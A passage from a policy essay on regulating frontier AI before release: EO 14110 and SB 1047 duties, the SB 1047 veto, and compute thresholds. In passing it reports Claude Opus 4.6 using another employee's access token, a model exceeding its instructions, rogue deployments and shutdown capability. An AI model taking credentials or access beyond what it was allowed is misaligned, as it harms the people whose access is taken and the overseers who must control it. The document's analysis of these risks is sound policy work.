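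No harm has followed, and the companies behaved much as a regulator would have wanted. They tested early, told the government and gave defenders time. But they did so voluntarily, and a duty beginning at release would not yet have applied to the models that made the discoveries.

### The case for waiting until release

An internal model has far fewer users than a public one. The company knows who they are, can record what they do and can withdraw their access immediately. Anthropic rated the overall risk from misaligned models as very low for Mythos Preview, though higher than for its predecessors. We should treat a company's rating of its own product with some caution, but METR's outside assessment also found that the companies could have shut down a rogue deployment if they had tried.

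Many harms also need wide distribution, since a fraudster can't use a model that only engineers in San Francisco can reach. Chan agrees that testing before release is probably necessary and can prevent many harms, including cybercrime by customers and the mass spread of knowledge about weapons. The public is also much better than a company's staff at defeating safeguards. The Centre for Future Generations recalls that users got around ChatGPT's protections within a day of its launch, despite extensive testing. Fine-tuning can remove such protections for as little as $200.

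Time before release can even make the public safer. *The Oracle's Gambit* (2026) uses game theory to compare releasing a model to everyone at once with giving it to defenders first, while attackers have only the previous generation. In its calibration, the head start reduces the frequency of attacks by about a quarter, from 0.34 to 0.26. This result comes from a game-theoretic model, so it is weaker evidence than a record of actual attacks, but it suggests that lawmakers should not assume a shorter wait before public release is always safer. The benefit depends on defenders getting access, which they don't have while a model stays entirely inside its developer.

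Checks at release have already changed what companies offer. Anthropic held back Mythos Preview from general release after finding how well it could discover and exploit software flaws. Axios reported in *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) that OpenAI said in September 2026 that its Astra model had reached a "critical" cybersecurity threshold, and that it would initially limit the strongest of those abilities to trusted testers. Both companies made these decisions themselves, but a law could require similar decisions at release. That would be early enough to guard against attacks by customers and the spread of weights that a developer was about to publish.

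Duties that begin at release protect only partly against a model that exceeds its instructions. They can stop a company from giving thousands of customers a model that steals access tokens, but they do not protect anyone during the weeks when staff are discovering that it does this. They also come late for preventing theft of the model's weights, because a developer that secures its servers only when it prepares for release has left the weights exposed since training.

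## What did Executive Order 14110 and SB 1047 require before and during training?

A law that protects a model's weights from the start has to apply before the developer has anything to sell. Two American measures were designed to apply at the development stage. President Biden's Executive Order 14110, signed on 30 October 2023, required companies to give the federal government information about large training runs. California's SB 1047, which the state legislature passed in August 2024, would have required developers to take safety measures before such a run began. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, and President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

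### What companies had to report

Section 4.2 of the order, printed in the Federal Register (2023), gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to begin requiring reports from companies that were developing "potential dual-use foundation models" or had shown that they intended to. The order defined a dual-use foundation model as a general-purpose model with at least tens of billions of parameters that performed well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. Such tasks included helping non-experts make biological weapons, automating cyberattacks and evading human control through deception. Safeguards that blocked dangerous requests did not exempt a model.

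Companies had to report their planned and ongoing training and how they protected it from sophisticated attackers. They had to report who owned and possessed the model weights and how they secured those weights. They also had to share the results of red-team tests, in which testers look for a model's flaws. The National Institute of Standards and Technology was to write guidance on this testing. Until it did, companies had to report the results of any tests they had run on biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, attempts to influence real or virtual events, and self-replication.

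These reporting duties did not depend on a release. Because intent to develop a covered model was enough, a company could owe a report before training began, and it still had to report if it kept the finished model to itself. But the order did not require companies to report what their staff used the model for. A company could have given the government a full account of how it guarded the weights without mentioning that the model was writing much of its software. Using the model to help train a successor might have counted as an activity "related to" developing a covered model, though the order left this unclear.

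The definition relied on what a model could do, which nobody knows for certain before training. The order therefore included "potential" models and set a compute threshold that applied until Commerce chose another. The threshold was 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for a model trained mainly on biological sequence data. The order does not explain why the biological threshold was a thousand times lower, but presumably the drafters thought a fairly small, specialised model could help someone design a dangerous pathogen.

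Companies also had to report their plans, but the executive order's threshold covered any model that "was trained" with this much compute. A company planning its first run of this size did not yet have such a model, so read literally, the order left it unclear whether that company had to report. Commerce later removed the doubt by referring to training runs instead of trained models.

Anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large computing cluster had a separate duty to report its existence, location and computing power. The duty applied to machines in a single data centre, linked by networks faster than 100 gigabits per second, that could in theory perform at least 10^20 operations per second. At full speed, a cluster at this threshold would complete 10^26 operations in about twelve days. Real training is slower, but such a cluster could still produce a reportable model within weeks.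 Owners had to report even if they had no plans to train anything, so officials could compare the list of clusters with the list of planned runs and ask about any gaps.

Section 4.2 also directed Commerce to propose rules that would have required American cloud companies to report foreign customers who used their machines to train large models that could be used for malicious cyber activity. The duty would have fallen on the cloud company, which the US government can regulate more easily than a developer abroad.

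Biden required the reports from developers and cluster owners under the Defense Production Act, which lets the president prepare American industry to support national defence. The Mercatus Center, a think tank at George Mason University, drew attention to the use of this Cold War-era law in an order that it saw as driven by broader worries, such as discrimination and job losses. Section 4.2 itself, though, deals with weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, which are much closer to defence. The act lets the president require reports, inspect records and premises, and take sworn testimony, so it suits a duty to inform. It would probably have been a weak basis for ordering a company to write a safety plan or stop a training run.

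### The Commerce Department's proposed rule

On 26 January 2024, Commerce met its 90-day deadline by sending a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developing or planning such models. In September it proposed a permanent system run by its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). The proposed rule (Federal Register, 2024) would cover American citizens, permanent residents and organisations, including universities and other non-profits, as well as anyone in the United States.

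Under the proposal, anyone carrying out a training run above 10^26 operations, or planning one within the next six months, would have had to notify BIS by email every quarter. A notice due on 15 April would have covered runs planned up to 15 October. BIS would have replied with questions on the subjects listed in the order and on any others relevant to safety, reliability or national security. The company would have had 30 days to answer these and seven days for any follow-up questions. A company that later had nothing to report would have had to confirm this for seven quarters in a row before it could stop reporting.

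BIS counted both pre-training and fine-tuning as training. It proposed raising the networking speed in the definition of a cluster from 100 to 300 gigabits per second, and left biological models to a separate survey.

The notices covered plans for the next six months, but because they were quarterly, a company could start a run before reporting it. A company that decided on 20 April to start a run on 1 May would already have sent its April notice. It would report the run on 15 July, two and a half months into training, and might not answer the first questions until mid-August, by which time a short run could be over. BIS would still have heard about most large projects before they began, because companies usually arrange chips and data well in advance. But the proposal gave BIS no power to delay or stop a run after reading a notice.

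In its announcement, the Bureau of Industry and Security said the information was vital for ensuring that these technologies are safe, reliable and able to withstand cyberattacks. But the proposed rule set no standards for any of these. According to the rule's official explanation, the government also wanted the information for industrial policy, to find out whether American companies were building models that the defence industry could use and whether government action was needed to stimulate more development.

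The reports would have required little work compared with training a model of this size. BIS estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds and that they would spend a total of 5,000 hours a year on the reports, or about 330 hours each if there were 15. BIS would have kept the answers confidential, so the public would have learned nothing directly.

Commerce never finished the rule. It took comments until 11 October 2024, and Trump revoked the executive order on 20 January 2025. AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), an entry in a database of AI laws and policies, lists the rule as neither enacted nor finalised. The revocation did not change the Defense Production Act, so a later president could use the same power. But the order lasted less than fifteen months and a president could end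 it alone, which shows how fragile this kind of duty is.

According to the Congressional Research Service, some tasks in Executive Order 14409, the voluntary scheme that Trump set up in 2026, resemble those in Biden's order. Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026) describes limited government access to models before release, for a shorter period than the 90 days in an earlier outline. Officials would therefore see a model when it is nearly ready for customers, whereas under Biden's order they could learn of it while it was still a plan. Because the access period is counted back from release, it would have no start date for a model that a company never intends to release.

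### What SB 1047 required before training

Section 22603(a) of SB 1047's final text listed what a developer would have had to do before "beginning to initially train" a model above the bill's thresholds of 10^26 operations and $100 million.

SB 1047 would have required a developer to have reasonable cybersecurity in place before training began, covering staff procedures and buildings as well as software. These measures would have had to guard against theft, misuse and unsafe modification of the model, including by skilled and well-funded attackers such as foreign intelligence services ("advanced persistent threats").

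The developer would also have needed the ability to carry out a "full shutdown", which meant stopping the training run, the model and every modified version under the developer's control. The shutdown would not have had to cover copies that other people had downloaded. When carrying one out, the developer would have had to consider whether a sudden shutdown could disrupt critical infrastructure.

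The most detailed duty was to write a safety and security protocol explaining how the developer would take reasonable care to avoid producing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm". The bill defined this to include mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that caused mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage. It also included comparable damage from a model that acted with little human oversight and did something that would be a crime if a person did it. The protocol had to set out how the developer would test for these risks and when it would shut the model down. Its requirements had to be specific enough for an outsider to check whether the developer had followed them.

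The developer had to describe in the protocol how its tests would address the possibility that someone could use the model to create another covered model in a way that might cause critical harm. A company would therefore have had to consider risky AI research by its own model before that model existed.

The developer had to make senior staff responsible for carrying out the protocol, publish a redacted copy, send that copy to California's Attorney General and show the Attorney General the full version on request. The blogger thezvi, in *Guide to SB 1047*, regards this openness as the bill's main effect, since people would know when companies were training such models and could criticise a poor plan. The executive order would not have achieved this, because companies reported to the government in confidence.

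The bill also placed duties on companies that rent out large computing clusters. If a customer used enough compute to train a covered model, the operator would have had to find out who the customer was, how it was paying and whether it intended to train one. The operator would also have had to keep records for seven years and be able to shut down the machines the customer was using. It would have shown its records to the Attorney General only on request, whereas the executive order required cluster owners to tell the government about their machines. A developer that trained on its own cluster would have had no operator checking on it under SB 1047, but would still have needed its own means of shutdown.

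### The duties before first use

A further set of duties, in section 22603(b), applied before release or before any use "not exclusively related to" the model's own training, its evaluation or legal compliance. That use could be entirely internal, such as an engineer asking the finished model to write code for the company's payroll system.

Before that first use, the developer had to assess whether the model could cause critical harm and record its tests in enough detail for others to repeat them. It also had to make sure, as far as reasonably possible, that people could trace the model's actions back to the model, and take reasonable care to put appropriate safeguards in place. Section 22603(c) prohibited both internal use and release if there was an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The definition of critical harm covered only harms that came from the developer's "creation, storage, use,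 or release" of the model, so the drafters evidently expected that a model could do damage without being released.

SB 1047 would also have required the developer to send the Attorney General a statement of compliance within 30 days of first using a model for anything other than training and evaluation, including internally. The statement would have needed the signature of the chief technology officer or someone more senior, the results of the assessment, and the chance that the protocol would fail to prevent critical harm. The executive order had no trigger tied as directly to internal use.

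Some of the later duties were less suited to internal models. The developer had to repeat the statement every year only if the model remained in, or available for, commercial or public use. A company that used its model only internally might therefore have filed just one statement, unless a court decided that using a model in one's own business is a commercial use. The developer also had to keep its protocol and test records for as long as the model was available to customers or the public, plus five years. It is unclear when that period would start or end for a model that was never available to either.

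No such condition applied to the annual audits by an outside firm, which were to start in 2026, or to the duty to report safety incidents to the Attorney General within 72 hours. Incidents included theft of the weights and a model acting on its own in ways no user had requested, but only if they demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm. Claude Opus 4.6 did something of this kind inside its own company when it used another employee's access token, but a link to mass casualties or $500 million of damage would have been hard to show.

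The *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary* explains that courts could fine a developer only if a violation caused harm or posed an imminent risk to public safety. The fine could be up to 10% of the cost of the model's training compute for a first violation and up to 30% for later ones. If a developer started training without a protocol but caused no harm or imminent risk, the Attorney General could ask a court to order it to comply or stop, but not to fine it.

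### What changed during drafting

The first versions of the bill required more of developers before training. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), an analysis prepared for an April hearing, describes a "positive safety determination", which a developer could make if it could reasonably rule out that its model had, or came close to having, a hazardous capability. The developer had to decide before training whether it could make this determination, and had to certify its conclusion under penalty of perjury to a new state body, the Frontier Model Division. If it could not rule out such a capability, it had to adopt cybersecurity measures, a way to shut the model down and a safety protocol.

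By June the drafters had renamed this the "limited duty exemption" and allowed developers to base it on comparisons with other models. A planned model qualified if it would score lower on all relevant benchmarks than a model that clearly lacked hazardous capabilities, and would be no more capable in general. A developer that claimed the exemption wrongly but in good faith could avoid liability by reporting the mistake within 30 days of finishing training and not operating the model until it complied with the other rules.

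The California Chamber of Commerce and other industry groups called both versions a "catch-22". A developer has to test a model to know what it can do, and has to train it before testing it, so judging its safety before training seemed impossible. They argued that the bill would prevent companies from training frontier models at all.

The Senate committee replied that the groups had misread the bill. A developer only had to decide whether it could make the safety determination. If it could not, it could still go ahead with training as long as it took the precautions. The committee expected that most developers would be unable to rule out danger at this stage.

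This was a good answer on the determination, but it didn't address another clause in the same version, which barred developers without a determination from starting to train a model if there remained an unreasonable risk that someone could use its hazardous capabilities to cause critical harm. To apply that clause, a developer would have needed some idea, before training, of what the model would be able to do. The industry groups had therefore found a weakness in the bill, although they were wrong that it stopped all training.

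The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection removed both provisions in June. Its *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024) gives two reasons for dropping the exemption. The first is that asking for an assessment of a model that did not exist was confusing. The second is that exempting some large models entirely made little sense in a bill premised on the idea that models above a certain size are inherently risky. The committee's marked-up text also deletes the duty to refrain from training. Every developer of a model above the threshold would now have to take the same kinds of precautions, whatever it expected the model to do.

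As the bill's duties before training became less demanding, its duties before use were extended to more kinds of use. Earlier drafts required safeguards before "commercial, public, or widespread use", which might not have included use by one small research team. The June amendments required an assessment before "using" the model at all, but their prohibition on dangerous models still applied only to commercial or public use. The final version extended the prohibition to internal use.

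The June wording created a new circular problem because it required the developer to assess the model before using it, but testing a model is a way of using it. The legislature fixed this in August by exempting training and reasonable evaluation, and thezvi points to the exemption as the way to avoid a catch-22. The exemption also set the boundary of internal use, probably unintentionally, because using the model for any other purpose now counted.

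Other changes in August, many suggested by Anthropic, made the bill milder. The drafters moved specific tests from before training to before deployment. They replaced "reasonable assurance" that a model would be safe with "reasonable care", the ordinary standard in negligence law. They also removed the Frontier Model Division from the bill and limited most fines to cases of harm or imminent risk.

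### Did developers still have to know the unknown?

The final version of SB 1047 largely met the objection that nobody can know a model's capabilities before training. A developer can secure its servers, build a way to shut the model down and plan its tests without knowing what the model will be able to do. Whether the bill applied also depended on things a developer can estimate, namely the planned compute and its market price at the start of training.

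Developers still had to do some forecasting, because SB 1047 required cybersecurity "appropriate in light of the risks associated with the covered model" and reasonable care to prevent unreasonable risks through other suitable measures. Suppose a company expected a model to have modest hacking skills and protected it accordingly, but found after training that it could break into most corporate networks. The original security would then look inadequate for such a valuable target.

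Such a company would not automatically have broken the law. Under the bill, a court deciding whether a developer had taken reasonable care would have considered the quality of the developer's protocol, how faithfully the developer had followed it, how thoroughly it had investigated the risks, and how the protocol compared with those of companies building similarly powerful models. The court would therefore have given more weight to how carefully the developer made its forecast than to whether the result was a surprise. This is a fair way to handle uncertainty, but companies would not have known exactly how much protection was enough until a court had decided some cases.

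A duty that any developer can meet without knowing how its model will turn out reveals little about that model. A protocol written before training can show that a company has a sensible plan but not that the model is safe, and two companies with equally good protocols might end up with very different models. The executive order had a similar limit, because BIS could have learned little more before training than a run's size, timing and security.

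### The governor's veto

Newsom noted in the *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Office of the Governor of California, 29 September 2024) that California is home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. Newsom objected mainly to how the bill chose which models to cover, arguing that its focus on the largest and most expensive ones could give the public a false sense of security. The Hill quotes a further passage warning that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous or more so, and that the bill might hold back useful innovation.

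The bill's text supports the complaint about small models. Starting in 2027, a state agency could have changed the compute threshold, but not the $100 million threshold, which would only have risen with inflation. If training a dangerous model became much cheaper, the legislature would have had to pass another law to cover it, as the Assembly committee acknowledged. The bill made a small exception by protecting employees who reported critical risks from models of any size. Still, the complaint is a better reason to cover more models than to cover none, and the veto left California with no such duties for models of any size.

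Newsom also objected that the bill applied stringent standards to even the most basic functions of a large model, without considering whether the system worked in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or used sensitive data. The bill did ignore the setting, but it required developers to assess the model as a whole, not every task it performed, and only for critical harm. Ignoring the setting was an advantage for internal use, because a law limited to areas such as hospitals or power stations could easily miss a model that an AI company uses to do its own research.

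The warning about innovation is harder to judge. SB 1047 required no licence or waiting period, so a company could start training as soon as its own precautions were in place. In *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, thezvi describes the required safeguards as mostly having a policy, disclosing it and following it. That description omits the ban on using a model that poses an unreasonable risk. The ban could have stopped a project worth hundreds of millions of dollars because of a disputed judgement. The annual audits would also have cost money.

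The California Senate Judiciary Committee noted that seven large companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, had already promised the White House in July 2023 that they would test their systems before release and protect unreleased weights. The bill would have turned these promises into law and gone further by also requiring tests before internal use.

Newsom's last main reason was that the bill did not rest on an "empirical trajectory analysis" of AI systems, and that regulation has to keep pace with the technology. *CalCompute* (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, 2025) quotes this passage and treats it as a call for better evidence. The bill did include ways to keep pace with the technology. It required developers to review their protocols and safeguards every year and, from 2027, required the state agency to update the compute thresholds annually in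 line with new research, though the cost threshold was fixed.

Newsom's veto was about the threshold. He did not object to the trigger, which started duties before training. He agreed that California should not wait for a catastrophe and called for safety protocols and "proactive guardrails". But he suggested looking at a system's actual risks instead of its cost and compute, and a developer can measure those risks only once it has a model. A law based on actual risks would have difficulty placing any duty before training, because nobody could say yet which models it covered.

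After the veto, Newsom set up a working group on frontier models, whose report led to SB 53. That law relies mainly on transparency and, unlike SB 1047, does not require developers to be able to shut their models down.

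## Can training compute pick out the right models in advance?

A law that applies before training has to identify models from their developers' plans, and a plan shows little about the future model except its training compute. The European Commission calls compute an imperfect proxy for what a model can do, but uses it because compute combines the model's size and the amount of its training data in one number that developers can estimate fairly easily.

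Compute also has some predictive value. If a developer keeps its methods the same and trains with more compute, the model's ability to predict text improves in a regular way, and the model usually gets better at other tasks too. But developers keep changing their methods, while the thresholds in these laws are fixed numbers.

### Estimating a training run

For large language models of the usual design, engineers use a simple approximation:

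training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The parameters are the model's weights, and the tokens are the words and pieces of words in the training text. As the model processes a token, each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition. Calculating how to adjust the parameters then takes about four more operations per parameter, for a total of about six per parameter for each token.

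Suppose a developer plans to train a model with 1 trillion parameters on 20 trillion tokens of text. The estimated training compute is 6 × 10^12 × (2 × 10^13), or 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP, which is above the American threshold. Using 16 trillion tokens would reduce the estimate to 9.6 × 10^25 FLOP, just below the threshold, and would probably produce a very similar model.

Many recent models have a "mixture-of-experts" design, in which each token passes through only a small part of the network. Estimates of their training compute therefore include only the parameters active for each token. If the trillion-parameter model used 50 billion of them at a time, training on the same 20 trillion tokens would take 6 × 10^24 FLOP, a twentieth of the first estimate and below the European threshold of 10^25. Developers like this design because it gets more ability out of each operation, but this also means that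 a legal threshold based on operations can miss capable models.

A developer can check the estimate by multiplying the number of chips, the running time, each chip's top speed and the share of that speed the developer expects to achieve. One of the European Commission's examples uses Nvidia's H100 chip at half its top speed of 989 trillion operations per second. At that rate, 30,000 chips would take about three months to perform 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP. The Commission accepts estimates within a 30% margin of error, so a provider could honestly report 8 × 10^24 FLOP for a run that ended slightly above 10^25.

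### What the thresholds mark

| Training compute | Rule | What the threshold marks |
|---|---|---|
| 10^23 FLOP | EU guidelines on the AI Act | A model that probably has general abilities, if it can generate language, or images or video from text |
| 10^23 FLOP, mainly on biological sequence data | Executive Order 14110 (revoked) | A specialised biological model that might pose a security risk |
| 10^25 FLOP | EU AI Act | A model that the law presumes to be among the most advanced |
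| 10^26 FLOP | Executive Order 14110 (revoked), SB 1047 (vetoed), SB 53 | A model at or beyond the largest scale of its time |
| 10^26 FLOP | South Korea's AI Basic Act | A system that needs extra safety measures, if it meets some further conditions |

The lower European threshold, 10^23 floating-point operations, is meant to indicate general ability and has little to do with danger. The European Commission chose it because developers typically use about that much compute to train a model with a billion parameters on a large amount of data. The Commission treats the figure only as an indication, so a model that just transcribes speech, plays chess or forecasts the weather does not count as general-purpose even at 10^24.

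The AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations has "high-impact capabilities", meaning that it matches or exceeds the most advanced models. The Commission expects that level to rise as the best models improve, but the compute threshold stays the same unless the Commission changes it through secondary legislation, which it can also use to add benchmarks.

No publicly known model had reached 10^26 FLOP when Biden signed his order in October 2023, so the threshold was aimed at future models. South Korea's AI Basic Act, which took effect in January 2026, leaves the threshold to a presidential decree. The decree also uses 10^26 but adds conditions about how advanced the technology is and how seriously the system could affect people. A model trained with 3 × 10^25 FLOP is presumed risky in Europe but falls below the thresholds in California and South Korea.

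### What counts towards the total

For the 10^23 threshold, the European Commission counts only the compute that directly changes the model's parameters. For the 10^25 threshold, it counts nearly everything that contributes to the model's abilities, including fine-tuning and the generation of private synthetic data. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten, it must count the compute for all 100. If it merges several models, it must add up the compute used to build each one.

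Providers can leave several large items out of the total, including testing, generating synthetic data that anyone can download, and training a separate reward model, which scores answers during reinforcement learning. They can also leave out research that helps "only through lessons learnt by humans", such as experiments that lead to a more efficient training method. It is unclear how this exemption applies when an AI model runs the experiments and draws the lessons, as internal models increasingly do.

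SB 53's list of what counts toward training compute does not mention synthetic data, so a developer could calculate different totals for the same model under EU and California rules.

The one-third rule for outside companies that modify a model is based on the original model's training compute because the same fine-tuning takes more compute on a larger model. If the modifier cannot find out or estimate the original total, the Commission substitutes a third of the relevant threshold, or about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for a model with systemic risk. Oddly, if the original was trained with 3 × 10^26 FLOP, a modifier that knows this figure can use about thirty times as much compute before the rule applies as one that cannot find out or estimate it. The Commission admits that few modifications currently reach the threshold.

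### The same ability for less compute

Developers keep finding ways to train equally good models with fewer operations. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a 2026 essay, collects three estimates in which the compute needed for a given level of performance halves every six to eight months. The estimates measure somewhat different things, and one is a guess by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Even at the slowest rate, performance that took 10^26 FLOP at the start would take about 4 × 10^24 three years later, so a threshold fixed at 10^26 would miss models as capable as those it first covered. With halving every six months, the same performance would take about 1.6 × 10^24.

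Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, paired public training recipes from 2019 to 2025 with public datasets from the same years to find out where the savings come from. They trained small models on the combinations and tested them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better recipes made it 3.7 times as efficient. If the two gains multiply, the total is about 44-fold in six years, and the required compute halved roughly every 13 months. That is slower than the other estimates, but Patel and Han's largest runs used only 10^19 FLOP. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains that many improvements do little in small runs and much more in large ones, so small experiments may understate what a frontier developer gains.

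The importance of data is a particular problem for the compute formula, which counts a token of carefully chosen mathematics the same as a token of advertising copy.

In December 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote on X that people tend to overestimate how much compute the company uses, according to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心. Most of the Claude models released that year took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, and many took far less. These included models that advanced the frontier.

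McCandlish was describing single training runs, so some of these models might pass 10^26 operations once the developer includes all the compute the law counts. If they don't, they are not frontier models under SB 53, however capable they are. Anthropic could still be a frontier developer because of another, larger run. But a threshold that was meant to be above existing models in 2023 may now be too high to cover several of the strongest models in the world.

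### OpenAI's record of pretraining loss

Measurements from OpenAI's chief scientist help to show how this happens. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, November 2026) reports the pretraining loss of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5. This loss measures how badly a model predicts text before reinforcement learning begins, so a lower number is better. To calculate it, the tester takes the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each correct next token, then averages the results (Raschka 2026, *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*).

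On a sample of OpenAI's own code, GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). A model that scored about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. These seemingly small differences mean that the typical probability given to the correct next token rose from about 37% for GPT-3.5 to 40% for GPT-4 and 47% for the third model.

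In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to the losses of OpenAI's released models and found a break in February 2026. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year before the break and by about 0.156 a year after it, seven times as fast. Under standard scaling laws, each further improvement takes more compute than the one before, so progress should have slowed.

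How much of a problem this is for compute thresholds depends on why the models improved. If OpenAI simply trained with far more compute, its models would have moved towards the thresholds as they improved, as legislators intended. If the improvement came from better data and methods, the models could have improved without getting any closer. OpenAI plotted its losses against dates, and Raschka would like to see them plotted against FLOP instead.

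One plausible answer is that both happened together. In the LessWrong forum post *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) points out that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. Its president, Greg Brockman, described the model codenamed Spud, from around March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. OpenAI could then have applied that research in several larger runs. gw presents this as the best explanation so far, not as an established fact.

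The measurement is also open to doubt. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that OpenAI tested its models on a small sample and may not have corrected for a change in how it splits text into tokens. The philosopher Toby Ord has suggested that the shape of the curve could be an artefact. Mowshowitz doubts this but does not rule it out.

Older evidence may be more useful for judging thresholds. Mowshowitz observes that the loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, although GPT-5.2 was much more capable. OpenAI made nearly all of that gain in capability after pretraining.

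### Reinforcement learning after the main run

Anthropic published its own pretraining losses two weeks later. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), the company's chief science officer, stresses that pretraining loss does not depend on reinforcement learning. GPT-4o and o3, an OpenAI model that reasons at length before answering, had almost the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on Anthropic's capability index. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, attributes much of the gain to reinforcement learning.

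The table in oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of Kaplan's article, also lists similar losses for Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet, which scored 130, 133 and 140. GPT-4.5 had a clearly lower loss than o3, about 0.876 against 0.902, but scored only 137.

Unlike pretraining loss, the legal compute totals include reinforcement learning. But the first reasoning models used so little compute for that stage that counting it made little difference. The research group Epoch AI explains that companies put their limited compute there because it brought very large gains for little compute. OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5, but GPT-5 was the better model. A compute threshold between the two would have covered GPT-4.5 and missed GPT-5.

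This gap may narrow, because companies have been scaling up reinforcement learning much faster than pretraining. As reinforcement learning's share of the compute grows, it will add more to the total, and Epoch AI expected GPT-6 to use more training compute than GPT-4.5. But a developer that planned a run of 8 × 10^25 FLOP might still decide months later to add a long period of reinforcement learning that takes the total past 10^26, too late for any duties that apply before training.

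*At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* (Ivanov) estimates how much models improve when pretraining loss stays constant, using 19 reasoning models with public weights released between January 2025 and July 2026. Ivanov predicted each model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, from its loss and release date. At the same loss, scores rose 6.9 points a year, about 52% of the 13.3 points a year by which the best open models improved. The 95% confidence interval for that share is 35% to 75%, and results for open models may not apply to the leading companies.

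A limit on pretraining loss would therefore miss roughly half of the progress in this sample. A compute threshold would probably miss more, because it also does not capture improvements in data and pretraining methods.

### Extra computation when the model is used

A finished model can often solve harder problems if it runs for longer, by writing out more reasoning or making several attempts. Producing a token takes about two operations per active parameter. If the trillion-parameter model from the worked example used all its parameters for each token, it would have to write 60 trillion tokens to match the compute used to train it. None of the compute used to write those tokens would count towards its training compute unless the developer trained a model on the results.

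It is hard to tell how much of the recent progress comes from running models longer, because several changes arrived within a few months of each other. Epoch AI found that capabilities accelerated at about the time developers began using more reinforcement learning, longer reasoning and more compute per task. One of its four measures showed no acceleration. On that benchmark, models get five attempts to submit working code and have no external tools, so they may have had less chance to benefit from these changes.

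METR researchers have proposed that models differ in how well they use additional output. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news summary, reports this as a possible reason why two capability indexes do not show the sharp break seen in OpenAI's loss figures. The hypothesis comes from a note that METR reviewed less thoroughly than its usual reports. If it is right, two models with the same training compute could perform similarly on short tasks but very differently on a task that runs for days.

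### Distilling a large model into a small one

In distillation, a developer trains a small model to imitate a large one. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported in January 2025 that it had fine-tuned small open models this way, using about 800,000 examples prepared with its large R1 model. One with 32 billion parameters beat OpenAI's o1-mini on several benchmarks.

When a provider trains a small model on text written by a large one, the European Commission does not require it to count the compute used to train the large model. Suppose the trillion-parameter model writes 1 trillion tokens of private training text, and the provider uses them to train a model with 50 billion parameters. Writing the text takes 2 × 10^24 FLOP, and training the small model takes 3 × 10^23 FLOP. The small model's total is 2.3 × 10^24 FLOP, less than a quarter of the European threshold, although the model that wrote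 its training text was trained with 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP.

The version of New York's RAISE Act that legislators passed in June 2025 also covered models distilled from a frontier model, if the compute for the distillation cost more than $5 million.

### Is a rough first filter good enough?

Supporters of compute thresholds can accept most of this evidence. They need a threshold only to decide which few companies should examine their models more closely, and tests can then show which models are dangerous. On this view, it does little harm if the threshold also catches some safe models, because a developer that has to send the government a short notice about one loses only some staff time. Audits and bans on use are a heavier burden, so a crude threshold suits a reporting duty better than a strict safety rule.

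European law comes closest to using compute in this way, because a provider whose model was trained with more than 10^25 FLOP can contest the presumption. The European Commission considers how far the model exceeds the threshold, among other things, but it will not accept the argument that safeguards have made a highly capable model safe. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent. SB 53 has no such procedure for individual models, so its threshold alone determines which models it covers.

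The defence works much better for harmless models that the filter catches than for dangerous ones that it misses. Later tests can clear a harmless model, but no duty requires anyone to test a dangerous model that falls below the threshold. Lowering the threshold from 10^26 to 10^25 would help for a while, but at the slower of the pace estimates above, it would make up for only about 27 months of progress. It would also bring in more ordinary models each year as chips got cheaper.

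Pachocki proposes that companies agree on common limits based partly on pretraining loss, and not pass each limit until they can understand and monitor their models well enough. Loss reflects improvements in data and methods. A METR employee quoted by Mowshowitz considers loss a much better basis for limits than compute alone, since efficiency gains appear to be a large part of the recent acceleration.

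But loss would make a poor legal threshold on its own. Kaplan warns that developers could shift the number through their training choices or the format of the test, and that a limit would push them towards reinforcement learning, which may be riskier. Ivanov gives an extreme example of manipulation, a model that never produces the letter Z, which would have an infinite loss but could still be extremely capable. Companies also measure loss on their own code, so their figures are not comparable. If a duty begins before training, the developer can only forecast the loss, and would base the forecast largely on compute.

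### The failures that matter most inside a company

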